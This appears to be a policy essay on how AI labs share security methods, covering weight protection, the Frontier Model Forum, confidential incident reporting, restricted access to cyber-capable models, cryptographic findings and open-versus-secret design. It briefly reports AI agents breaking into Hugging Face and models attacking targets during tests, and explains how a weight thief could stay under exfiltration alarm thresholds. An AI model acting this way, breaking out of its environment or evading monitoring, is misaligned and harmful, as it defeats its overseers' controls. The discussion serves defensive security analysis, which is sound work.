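Security principles and designs therefore transfer between organisations, detection rules mostly do not, and software falls somewhere in between. Ladish took a similar view in 2024. He thought that securing weights required few fundamental inventions, because people already knew how to secure most of the pieces, and that the difficulty was applying this knowledge to very complicated systems. A lab that uses published methods avoids much of the expense of working out what to build, but it still has to pay for building it.

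One company also can't build everything it needs in-house. Ladish argued that only a state's hackers and spies could properly test defences against other states, because they can do things that hired testers can't, such as planting spies among a lab's staff. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's policy, reports a similar worry that the company may be unable to meet its higher security levels alone.

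### Nuclear locks and tacit knowledge

The history of nuclear weapons offers a harder test, because governments had strong reasons both to share protective technology and to keep it secret. In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Ding (2024) asked why the United States gave such technology to some countries and withheld it from others. Ding studied two kinds. Safety technology prevents accidental explosions, for example with sensors that distinguish a normal flight from a fall off a truck. Security technology prevents people from using a weapon without permission. The best-known example is the permissive action link (PAL), an electro-mechanical lock that opens only with a code.

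A country may have reason to share PALs even with its enemies, because an unauthorised launch by one side could start a war that kills people on both. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, thought that any country that acquired nuclear weapons should get help with these locks. Other officials were more hesitant. Sharing might look like approval of another country's weapons, and a country with safer weapons might handle them more boldly.

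Earlier scholars mostly explained the American decisions by these political drawbacks and the risk of spreading nuclear weapons. Ding added an explanation based on the technology itself, and tested it on four cases using interviews and archives. The United States shared basic safety and security technology with the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. It withheld more complex technology from China between 1990 and 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared complex technology with Russia between 1994 and 2007.

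Ding argues that complexity matters because of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. Someone can explain in a sentence the idea of a lock that opens with a code. A complex system takes much more explaining, and the scientists who do it must avoid giving away secrets about the weapons. Scientists on both sides need to trust each other, and they build that trust through close technical cooperation. Without that cooperation, a government may withhold help even when it wants the other side's weapons to be safer.

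Two-person approval is somewhat like a basic PAL, since a reader can understand the rule without having met its inventors. An isolated facility for model weights is more like the complex technology. Its design may be public, but a lab would still want to ask people who had run one which parts fail and which shortcuts staff take when hurried. If Ding is right, reluctance to share the hardest methods may come partly from a lack of trust between engineers, which their employers could address.

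The analogy has serious limits. Ding explains why the United States did or didn't share technology, and his four cases don't measure how much a recipient could have built from documents alone. The United States is the only giver in all four, and the cases differ in more than technical cooperation. Russia already had an enormous arsenal, so helping it carried less risk of creating a new nuclear power than helping Pakistan did. With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of technical cooperation from the effects of these other differences.

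AI labs also have ways to move know-how that nuclear states mostly lacked. A lab can hire engineers from other companies. Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team by 2024, came with long experience at Google and no doubt brought a lot of unwritten knowledge. A lab can also release working code, which contains many small decisions that a written description would leave out. And most of its security methods come from ordinary computing, where explaining a defence gives away much less than explaining the inside of a warhead.

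Two thefts suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge can slow down a rich and patient state but won't necessarily stop it. In early 2022 hackers stole chip designs and other files from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. DasSarma thought the thieves' customers would struggle to use them, because making chips takes very skilled people and Nvidia would have moved on by the time anyone had built something from the files. She thought the easiest way to catch up was to hire Nvidia's staff. By contrast, according to Ladish, China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost the United States more than $50 billion, and used a lot of them in a similar aircraft of its own.

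RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from PALs. Experts who already know each other can cooperate more easily later, so it may be worth starting contact early. But technical help with safety might also improve China's AI capabilities, so risk-management protocols and incident reports may be safer subjects. These are also fairly portable, but RAND recommends them because they reveal less about the technology. Frontier labs in the same country have less to fear from technical conversations, although they are still competitors.

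### Do coding agents make adaptation cheaper?

Much of the rebuilding in the table above is programming, and AI agents are now good at that. An agent could connect an approval service to another lab's storage or search a large body of code for every program that reads the weights. Engineers find this work slow and tedious. If it comes to take little effort, many methods that now suit only the lab that built them will become usable at others.

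The labs have been moving toward using their own models for security work. By 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. In August 2026 OpenAI was investing in using its models to test the boundaries of its research environment against simulated attacks, and it expected models to do most security work soon.

However, the same announcement also provides the best evidence that adaptation still took a lot of time and work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way of running code, but then had to review the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume and which needed changes. It also paused one kind of training on its upcoming models for two weeks while it strengthened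 its defences and monitoring. In mid-August, its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold.

Most of the methods were familiar, such as stronger sandboxes, separated networks and fewer permanent permissions. OpenAI knew them well and had some of the world's best coding models, yet it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting the new standards. A smaller lab would have fewer jobs to move, but it would also have a smaller staff to do the work.

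This is one company in an emergency, and OpenAI did not separate the cost of programming from the cost of deciding on new rules, testing them and stopping research in the meantime. It also had good reason to be careful about what it let its agents do. The work might go much faster in calmer conditions. Still, the episode shows that a lab with excellent coding agents can take a long time to adapt known methods to its own systems.

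Some parts of the work will probably stay slow. An AI agent can draft a list of suitable approvers, but it can't make them willing to refuse an impatient senior colleague. It also can't vet staff or construct a building. To adapt a control well, it would need detailed knowledge of the lab's defences, and a lab that regards its own models as a possible insider threat should hesitate to give them that knowledge.

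A lab that lets an agent adapt a published control still needs a person, or another well-tested system, to attack the result. In 2022 DasSarma worried that code-writing models would help people deploy software without thinking about security. She had seen a post about a function that was supposed to return a random number but always returned eight, with a note that the number had been chosen at random when the code was written. Current models are far better than that, but a security control can go wrong in much the same way, by passing every test that someone thought to write while leaving one route to the weights unguarded.

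The 2022 commenter hoped that security workers could choose whom they help by doing bespoke engineering. That would be harder if designs became easier to adapt. An engineer who publishes a design today because hardly anyone else could use it should expect more people to be able to use it, perhaps within a year or two. Small safety groups would gain a lot, and so would organisations that the engineer would never have agreed to work for.

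## The case for sharing within a limited group

An organisation can share security knowledge with people who can defend a system and keep it from those who would attack the system. Software companies have long done this with flaws in their products through coordinated disclosure.

Any sharing group needs rules about who may join, what members share, how they may use it and when it becomes public. A publication date is easy to set for a browser flaw, which loses most of its danger once people have installed the fix. It is much harder to set for a detection rule, because a thief can benefit from knowing the rule for as long as the lab relies on it.

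Limited sharing also makes it easier to pass on tacit knowledge, because members of a small group can ask each other questions that readers of a published report usually can't ask its authors. The engineers who share their methods retain some control over who benefits, at least while the other members keep the methods confidential.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, runs the main sharing arrangement among AI labs. In *The AI Security Landscape*, its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which the Forum announced in March 2025. The Forum took about a year to settle the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind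 Information-Sharing Agreement*.

The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in the models themselves. Examples include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and ways of corrupting its training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission. Members can tell each other who may be attacking, by what route and what traces to look for.
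- Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks.

In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures and no example of an attack that a warning had stopped, so outsiders can't tell how much the members share.

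Most of this information is about attacks. Only the safety protocols sound like a defence. There is little public evidence that labs give each other complete designs for protecting model weights. The Forum planned to try sharing with non-members next, starting with other frontier companies. It also wanted to develop resources for the wider safety field that would be too sensitive to publish. The core agreement doesn't extend to university groups, but these resources might eventually reach them.

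### Confidential incident reports

The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed sharing within a much larger group. Its draft Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) guidelines of August 2026 are separate from its free tools. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), and the Linux Foundation published the draft for comment.

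Under SAFE, an organisation would report in confidence a security incident, a misbehaving AI agent or a near miss. The Alliance would analyse the report, warn anyone affected and look for controls that keep failing across its members. It would then publish recommendations, as Tarre (2026) explains in *Linux Foundation seeks AI security incident sharing rules*. Suppose five companies each find that an agent has escaped through the same badly configured software. Each might treat the escape as a one-off, but the Alliance would see the pattern and could warn everyone without naming the five.

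This division makes sense because other organisations need the lesson but rarely need to know whose system failed. American aviation has a similar system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots since the 1970s. Pilots who file reports also get some protection from penalties, and AI companies may want similar protection before they describe an embarrassing failure.

SAFE's biggest weakness in August was its membership. The Alliance formed days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its own models had attacked targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, so the Alliance lacked the organisations whose incidents were most worth studying.

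### Restricted access to models that find flaws

A lab whose model finds software flaws has to decide who may use the model, as well as who is told about each flaw. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, access to its Mythos model through Project Glasswing. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, the company was worried because Mythos had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two.

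OpenAI aimed to offer similar tools to a much larger group, including thousands of verified users and hundreds of security teams, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI broadens AI cyber tools as arms race heats up*. Anthropic started with the makers of software that almost everyone uses, so one repair could protect millions of people. OpenAI's approach could reach a defender at a regional bank whose software Microsoft and Apple have never seen. But a verified user can still be dishonest or lose a password, and thousands of users give an attacker many more chances than 50 organisations do.

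Limiting access to a short list of users doesn't guarantee security either, if the reported breach of Mythos through a contractor's access on launch day happened as described. OpenAI has since become more cautious. In September it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It planned a broad release but would at first give only trusted testers the most powerful cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

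Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, sets out the best case for restriction in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*. A capable model could give many more people the advanced skills that elite state hackers already have. Restricting it won't stop the most determined attackers, but it can raise their costs and buy time. Baloo nevertheless thinks restrictions hurt defenders more, since the same ability finds a flaw whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it. Small companies, unlike large ones, can't make up for a missing tool by hiring people.

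Aisle's business depends on this kind of work, so Baloo has an interest in wide access. The point about small defenders is still good, but access alone won't close the gap. Roger Grimes of the security firm KnowBe4 told Mitchell that around 95% of the flaws reported by some earlier AI tools weren't real. Anthropic had not released a false-positive rate for Mythos. At 95%, a hospital's only security engineer could spend all their time checking false alarms.

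Restricting access may not give the first defenders a long head start. According to Schneier on Security, Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. This doesn't show that those models could have found the flaws unaided, because a flaw is easier to find after someone has announced roughly where it is.

### The December 2026 cryptographic findings

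The labs have also found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics behind secure communication, and treated them very differently depending on who was at risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks found with Mythos. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. HAWK's designers later withdrew it, as The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) notes, so publication helped keep a weak scheme out of service.

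The findings that emerged in December concerned cryptography already in use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation of unexpectedly fast progress. These conversations began in the summer and stayed secret for months. VandeHei reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

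More people were then told in stages. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and its chief technology officer confirmed that it was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). On 2 December, US agencies told the public that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

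Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies were moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027.

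Defenders can respond to the findings without knowing what the flaw is, by switching to post-quantum standards that NIST had already published and that the findings don't affect. A browser's maker, by contrast, needs the details of a flaw to fix it. The labs could therefore recommend the switch publicly while keeping the details of the attack private.

However, people can infer something about a weakness even from the instructions for fixing it. The NSA's guidance listed the encryption methods that operators should remove. The programmer Filippo Valsorda inferred from that list that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, which are widely used to secure websites. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects this and other guesses. A foreign intelligence agency can read the same guidance, and probably employs people who can draw the same inference.

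The secrecy also makes planning harder for defenders. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Everyone else has to plan from hints, and changing encryption in a rush can take important systems offline. Britain's existing timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030 to switch, so the labs may have to keep their methods secret for years.

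According to VandeHei, the Trump administration wanted more than secrecy and asked the labs to pause this research, partly because some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the labs paused. In *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), Khaleej Times interprets the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were continuing their tests.

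Goldwasser (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully while others assess and repair the damage, but she argues against slowing discovery itself. Her reasons are that cryptography has become strong largely because people keep attacking it openly, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and the article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

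The December findings give her argument some support, since two labs found weaknesses separately within months of each other, and a third could presumably do the same. But both had unreleased models to work with, and an adversary with weaker models might need much longer. A lab that continues the research also creates something worth stealing. If the labs are at or just below SL3, a capable state might get the attack sooner by stealing it from one of them than by working it out itself. The case for continuing therefore depends partly on how well the lab can guard what it finds.

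### What laws make developers publish

Governments have started to require some openness about security, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

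| Rules | What developers say publicly about security | What they may leave out | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | How they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger their cybersecurity, public safety or national security | To the state within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A safety framework much like California's | Sensitive details, on similar grounds | To the state within 72 hours |
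| EU code, published in July 2025 | A summary of their safety and security framework, where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Details that would undermine their protections, and sensitive commercial information | To the EU's AI Office, within 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

SB 53 doesn't prescribe a level of security. A developer must describe its practices, follow that description, give the public a general reason for anything it removes from the published version, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Signatories to the EU code give the AI Office their unredacted framework, which states the kinds of attacker their security should stop. A company could satisfy these rules by publishing that it limits access to model weights and monitors outgoing data, without revealing who has access or what triggers an alert.

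That is useful for holding a company to its word, but another lab's engineers would learn little from it. The duty to report incidents also has a large gap. In California, theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could copy a model and use it secretly for years without triggering this duty.

Reports to a regulator also serve a different purpose from sharing among labs. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes reporting as a one-way notice after something has gone wrong, which gives the authorities oversight. Sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and helps others prevent the next incident. The slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. A lab would hesitate to warn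 its competitors about a near miss if the warning might also start a deadline for reporting to a regulator.

### Why members hold back

In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed an economic problem with voluntary sharing. In their model, a firm that receives security information from others can reach the same level of protection for less money, so all firms can gain if they all share. But each firm would like to receive information without giving any, and if they all try this, they invest too little in security.

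A simplified version with two labs shows why. Suppose each lab wants protection worth $30 million. Its protection equals its own spending plus a share, *s*, of whatever the other lab spends, provided that the other lab passes on what it learns:

protection of A = spending of A + *s* × spending of B

Let *s* be one half. If neither lab shares, each spends $30 million. If both share, each spends $20 million and gets another $10 million worth of protection from its partner. Suppose B stops sharing while A continues. A gets no help and has to spend the full $30 million. Half of that benefits B, which needs to spend only $15 million. By not sharing, B saves $5 million and makes A spend $10 million more. A will probably stop sharing too, which returns both labs to spending $30 million each.

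The value of *s* depends on what the labs share. It is close to one for a warning about an attacker's internet address, which the other lab can block in minutes, and much lower for a custom defence that the other lab must rebuild. This may help explain why the Forum's agreement mostly covers threats and flaws.

AI labs have a stronger reason to share than the firms in this example, because a model stolen from one lab can harm the others. The Forum is also small enough for members to notice if one of them never contributes. But they can't easily tell what a member has withheld, and this is even harder in an alliance of 120. A group could make membership depend on regular contributions, but members might then submit many trivial reports. Meserole recommends focusing on information that people can act on.

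American antitrust law is another reason for caution. It forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies worry that regular meetings with rivals will look like such an agreement. The risk from ordinary threat reports is small. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, since the information is usually technical and has little to do with prices. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. But Congress let the act lapse for several weeks in late 2025 before reviving it temporarily, so companies can't safely build a permanent scheme on it.

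Other conversations between labs are riskier. If two labs tell each other what their unreleased models can do, they also learn about each other's future products. An agreement to delay a release until both have installed a particular control might improve security, but customers would have fewer products to choose from in the meantime. A smaller competitor excluded from the group could also lose business if customers came to treat membership as a sign of good security.

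The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure that it complies with antitrust law. Meserole still asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when information they voluntarily give government agencies could become public. Until companies have that guidance, their lawyers will probably tell them to share less than the law allows.

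### Who decides who gets protected?

Sharing with a limited group means leaving others out. Schneier on Security objects that Anthropic, a private company, decided alone which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. If it overlooked the software that runs a hospital or a power grid, the mistake would harm people who had no say in the decision. Mythos was also likely to be worst at finding flaws in unusual software of this kind, so an outsider who knew the software well might have used Mythos to find more flaws than Anthropic's engineers could.

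Publishing everything at once would not treat everyone equally either. Attackers would learn of each flaw on the same day as hospitals, and hospitals would be slower to act. Somebody has to hear first, and it is reasonable to start with those who can repair the software that most people use. The objection about unequal treatment applies more strongly to how Anthropic made the choice. Schneier on Security calls for independent audits, published figures on how well such models perform, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. None of these would require Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone.

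Governments are not obviously better at choosing. Under the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials decide whether to disclose a flaw they have found or keep it for their own use. Baloo praises the process because officials consider whether society gains more from disclosure or from secrecy. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. The NSA, which was one of the first to hear about the December findings, has a conflict of interest because it both breaks codes and protects them.

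Independent experts could make some of these choices. In November 2026, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to advise on how to disclose newly found weaknesses, though AI labs are free to ignore its advice. One member, Chris Peikert, had already asked the labs to give academic cryptographers their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. According to Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*, the group's website did not explain how it would select cases or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority.

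Labs could answer part of the objection without waiting for a new institution. They could publish the criteria for joining a restricted programme, let rejected organisations appeal to someone outside the lab, and set a date for reviewing each secret. Publishing the criteria gives an attacker very little help, and it would let a small hospital supplier or university group see why it was refused and what it would need to change.

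## Is a defence weaker once attackers can read about it?

Labs that share security methods only with chosen partners assume that attackers would gain something from reading them. Cryptographers have long doubted this, at least for ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "system" Kerckhoffs meant the tables, codebooks and devices. Many officers needed the codebooks, and the enemy might capture one in any battle. The key, a small piece of information that the correspondents choose and can change, still had to be secret.

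Kerckhoffs wrote this rule for armies that use one system for years. He thought many ingenious methods would be good enough for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. A detection rule that five engineers know and can change within hours is closer to that situation than to an army's.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the mathematician Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". If the enemy doesn't know which type of cipher is in use, Shannon treated the choice of type as part of the key. Hiding which of three equally likely types is in use adds less uncertainty than two coin tosses, while a modern key can add as much as 256 tosses. The work first appeared in a confidential report dated 1946, so Shannon evidently saw no contradiction between assuming that the enemy knows a system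 and keeping quiet about it.

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computer systems and called it open design. They went further than Kerckhoffs and wrote that a design should not be secret, so that reviewers could examine it and sceptical users could convince themselves that it worked. They also admitted that people used to military security often disagreed, since a secret design can make a break-in more expensive and more likely to be detected.

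These authors all claim that security should not depend on the design being secret, but none of them wanted to publish every detail. A lab can follow the principle by building defences that would hold even if a thief had the plans, while still keeping the plans secret.

*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) generalises the advice to any security system: have as few secrets as possible, and make them easy to replace. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* (Gantmann and Akhawe) argues that people often forget the part about replacement. That part matters a lot for AI labs. A lab can replace a leaked password in minutes, but it may need a year to rebuild if attackers learn a building's weak point.

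### Anderson's symmetry result

Even a well-designed system contains mistakes, and publishing its design might help attackers find them. Anderson argued in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* that, under standard assumptions about software reliability, publishing the design helps defenders equally.

Suppose testers working at random find flaw *i* at an average rate of *Eᵢ* per hour. The chance that it is still undetected after *t* hours is e^(−*Eᵢt*). If the testers fix each flaw as soon as they find it, the rate at which someone will hit a remaining flaw is

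*E*(*t*) = sum over all flaws of *Eᵢ* × e^(−*Eᵢt*)

After *t* hours the easy flaws are mostly gone, and the very obscure ones add little because hardly anyone will hit them. Most of the danger comes from flaws that take roughly *t* hours to find. Suppose the program started with about as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000 hours, and so on up the scale. The number of flaws in the dangerous range then stays about the same as testing continues, but each takes longer to hit. The sum becomes

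*E*(*t*) ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. Twice as much testing halves the danger.

Now hide the design, so that every flaw takes λ times as long to find. Attackers slow down by a factor of λ. But if the testers also had to work without the design, their *t* hours did only as much good as *t*/λ hours of open testing. The two effects cancel:

(1/λ) × *K*/(*t*/λ) = *K*/*t*

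This cancellation requires many independent flaws, random testing and immediate repairs. It also requires that hiding the design slows defenders as much as attackers, which is plausible for commercial software that tens of thousands of outsiders test without seeing the code. At an AI lab, secrecy slows only the attackers, because the engineers who test a private system can read its design.

Anderson's formula extends to this case. If insiders have tested for *T* hours with the design in front of them, a thief without it faces a failure rate of *K*/(λ*T*). Publishing removes the λ but adds hours of testing by friendly outsiders. The lab gains only if those outsiders contribute more than (λ − 1) × *T* hours. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems, so outsiders would have to do at least two to four times as much testing as the lab's own staff. A widely used tool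 such as gVisor could easily attract that much testing, but the program that guards one company's weight store probably couldn't.

Anderson never claimed that real systems are symmetrical, and listed many conditions that tip the balance:

- Repairs take time. IBM once fixed flaws in its mainframe software only the eighth time customers reported them. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, recalls giving a vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, all of which the vendor spent arguing about which department was to blame. Attackers benefit from openness during such delays.
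- Software keeps changing. Most flaws are in recent code, and an attacker who can read the source can see which parts are new.
- Flaws can be related. Banks had used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders had looked at them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
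- Programmers may write more carefully if they expect strangers to read their work. Deadlines push commercial programmers the other way.
- Hostile testers find more than testers paid by the vendor. When Sky TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek*, German students who could no longer watch it legally put considerable energy into breaking the encryption.
- Volunteers mostly fix what annoys them. An enemy government can pay people to study the dull parts that volunteers ignore.
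- Vendors may sit on bad news to protect their reputation, and users may leave it to others to report flaws.

The banks' processors are the most worrying example for a lab that relies on secrecy. Their obscurity seems to have protected them for two decades, but it also kept away people who might have found the weaknesses while there was still time to redesign the machines.

### A million flaws

Anderson's earlier paper, *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), describes a different problem, which defenders face whether or not they publish. In its example, a part-time hacker for the Irish Republican Army tries to break into a British Army computer. The software has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The hacker has 1,000 hours a year. The army's expert has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours.

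The hacker can expect to find one flaw in the first year:

1,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1

The defender finds about 10,000 flaws, or 1% of the total, so the chance that the defender has already fixed the hacker's flaw is also about 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 flaws and 10%, which don't follow from his inputs.) To have an even chance of fixing that flaw, the defender would need about 690 million hours, or 69 years at the same pace.

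Anderson's symmetry result doesn't apply to this example, because every flaw in it is equally hard to find. If publishing the code made both sides five times faster, the hacker would find about five flaws and the defender would have fixed only about 5% of the total, so openness would help the attacker almost fivefold. The effect of publishing therefore depends partly on how the difficulty of finding flaws varies, which nobody knows in advance for a new system. Anderson cites a study of flaw databases by Eric Rescorla, who found that the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks very slowly, as it does in this example, and may hardly shrink at all.

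Some things can reduce the hacker's advantage. If only 1% of the flaws affect security, the hacker needs 100 times as much work, though 100 volunteers could do it. One repair, such as a better compiler, may also remove a whole family of flaws. The most useful option for an AI lab is to make the critical part very small. If a gatekeeper program had ten such flaws, the hacker would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one in a year. This supports the SL5 Standard's choice to limit outgoing data at a single boundary, where a small device can enforce the limit.

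### Swire's model

Many defences, such as alarms, can fail even when they contain no mistakes, because a thief has learned how to avoid them. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, Swire (2001) explains when it helps to hide such defences. Swire, a law professor who had worked on encryption policy in the Clinton administration, wanted to know why soldiers hide their defences while programmers say there is no security through obscurity.

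His main example is a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in. Anyone who survives will walk around it next time, and may tell friends or post its location online. The owner can respond by digging several pits, or fill in old ones and dig new ones at unpredictable times, so that even a perfect map from last week is useless.

Hiding a defence is most valuable if the defence is likely to stop the first attack, attacks are rare, attackers learn little from each attempt and can't share what they learn, and the defender can change the defence before the next attempt. Most of these conditions fail for mass-market software, because an attacker can buy a copy, try thousands of attacks at home and publish whatever works.

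Swire makes an exception for surveillance. A burglar who falls into a pit learns where it is, but can walk past a hidden camera every night without learning that it exists. A high wall works even though everyone can see it, and the sight of it can deter attackers from trying.

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a later version of Swire's model, in which he compared how much disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Secrecy suits an army because it can identify its own people and order them to install a better defence. Disclosure works better where many independent users need protection and nobody can inform only the friendly ones. Within its own buildings, an AI lab is like an army, but the field as a whole, which includes universities and small safety groups, is much more like the independent users.

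Security specialists answered Swire within days of seeing the 2004 draft. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) praised the paper but called the model only "semi-mathematical", because it rates each factor high or low without numbers. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected that people who favour disclosure don't recommend disclosing everything. That is right, and it makes the choice easier because a lab can decide separately about each detail.

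Aitel (2004), who worked at the security firm Immunity, rejected the comparison with physical security altogether, because people notice when someone steals their chair but may not know when someone has hacked them. This is a serious problem for a lab because a thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place. The lab can't wait for the first attack before changing its hidden defences, so it has to change them on a schedule. Aitel's point doesn't refute Swire's reasoning about what attackers learn, though.

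### Four measures at an AI lab

Anderson's and Swire's questions apply fairly directly to AI labs, although neither was writing about them. The answers differ a lot between four common security measures.

| Measure | Can an attacker practise cheaply? | What a failed attempt teaches | How quickly the lab can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption design | Yes, on the attacker's own computers | A great deal | Keys quickly, the design over years |
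| Limit on outgoing data | Only from inside the network | The limit, if the attacker times a transfer | Slowly, if hardware enforces it |
| Alarm threshold | Only from inside, at the risk of detection | Little if the alarm is silent, much more if it blocks the transfer | Within hours |
| Staff vetting | No, each attempt takes a recruit and perhaps months | The questions, but not necessarily the reason for rejection | Slowly |

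A lab can safely publish its encryption design, including the algorithms and the rules for handling keys. Attackers can study a cipher for as long as they like without the lab noticing, so the cipher has to withstand that study anyway, and thousands of outside cryptographers can help test a standard one. The weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 show that such testing can miss flaws for decades, but a cipher that a lab invented and kept secret would have far fewer testers. The lab should keep its keys secret, and probably also its list of products and versions. Publishing the SL5 Standard's rule about using two makers of encryptor does little harm, but if the lab named the makers, a spy agency would know which of the flaws it has kept secret to exploit.

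A limit on outgoing data resembles Swire's wall, because an SL5-style limit of a terabyte a year holds back a thief who has read about it just as well as one who hasn't. An intruder could measure the limit in an afternoon, so hiding the number achieves little. The lab can publish the design and even an approximate figure. It should assume that the thief will compress the weights, since shrinking them to a quarter of their size would cut a year-long theft to three months. The details worth hiding are any exceptions to the limit, the schedule for moving data on physical media, and any way for staff to raise the limit remotely. Publishing is riskier if ordinary software enforces the limit, because a thief who takes over that software can switch the limit off.

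Alarm thresholds are the best candidates for secrecy. Suppose a lab has no hardware limit on outgoing data but raises an alarm if an account sends out more than 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who knows this can take 9 gigabytes a day and have the whole terabyte in about 111 days. A thief who doesn't know might take only 1 gigabyte a day to be safe, which would take 1,000 days and give the lab far longer to notice other signs of the theft. If the alarm also blocks the transfer, a thief can find the threshold by trial and error. Seven attempts could locate a threshold between 1 and 100 gigabytes to within about 1 gigabyte, though staff should have noticed by then.

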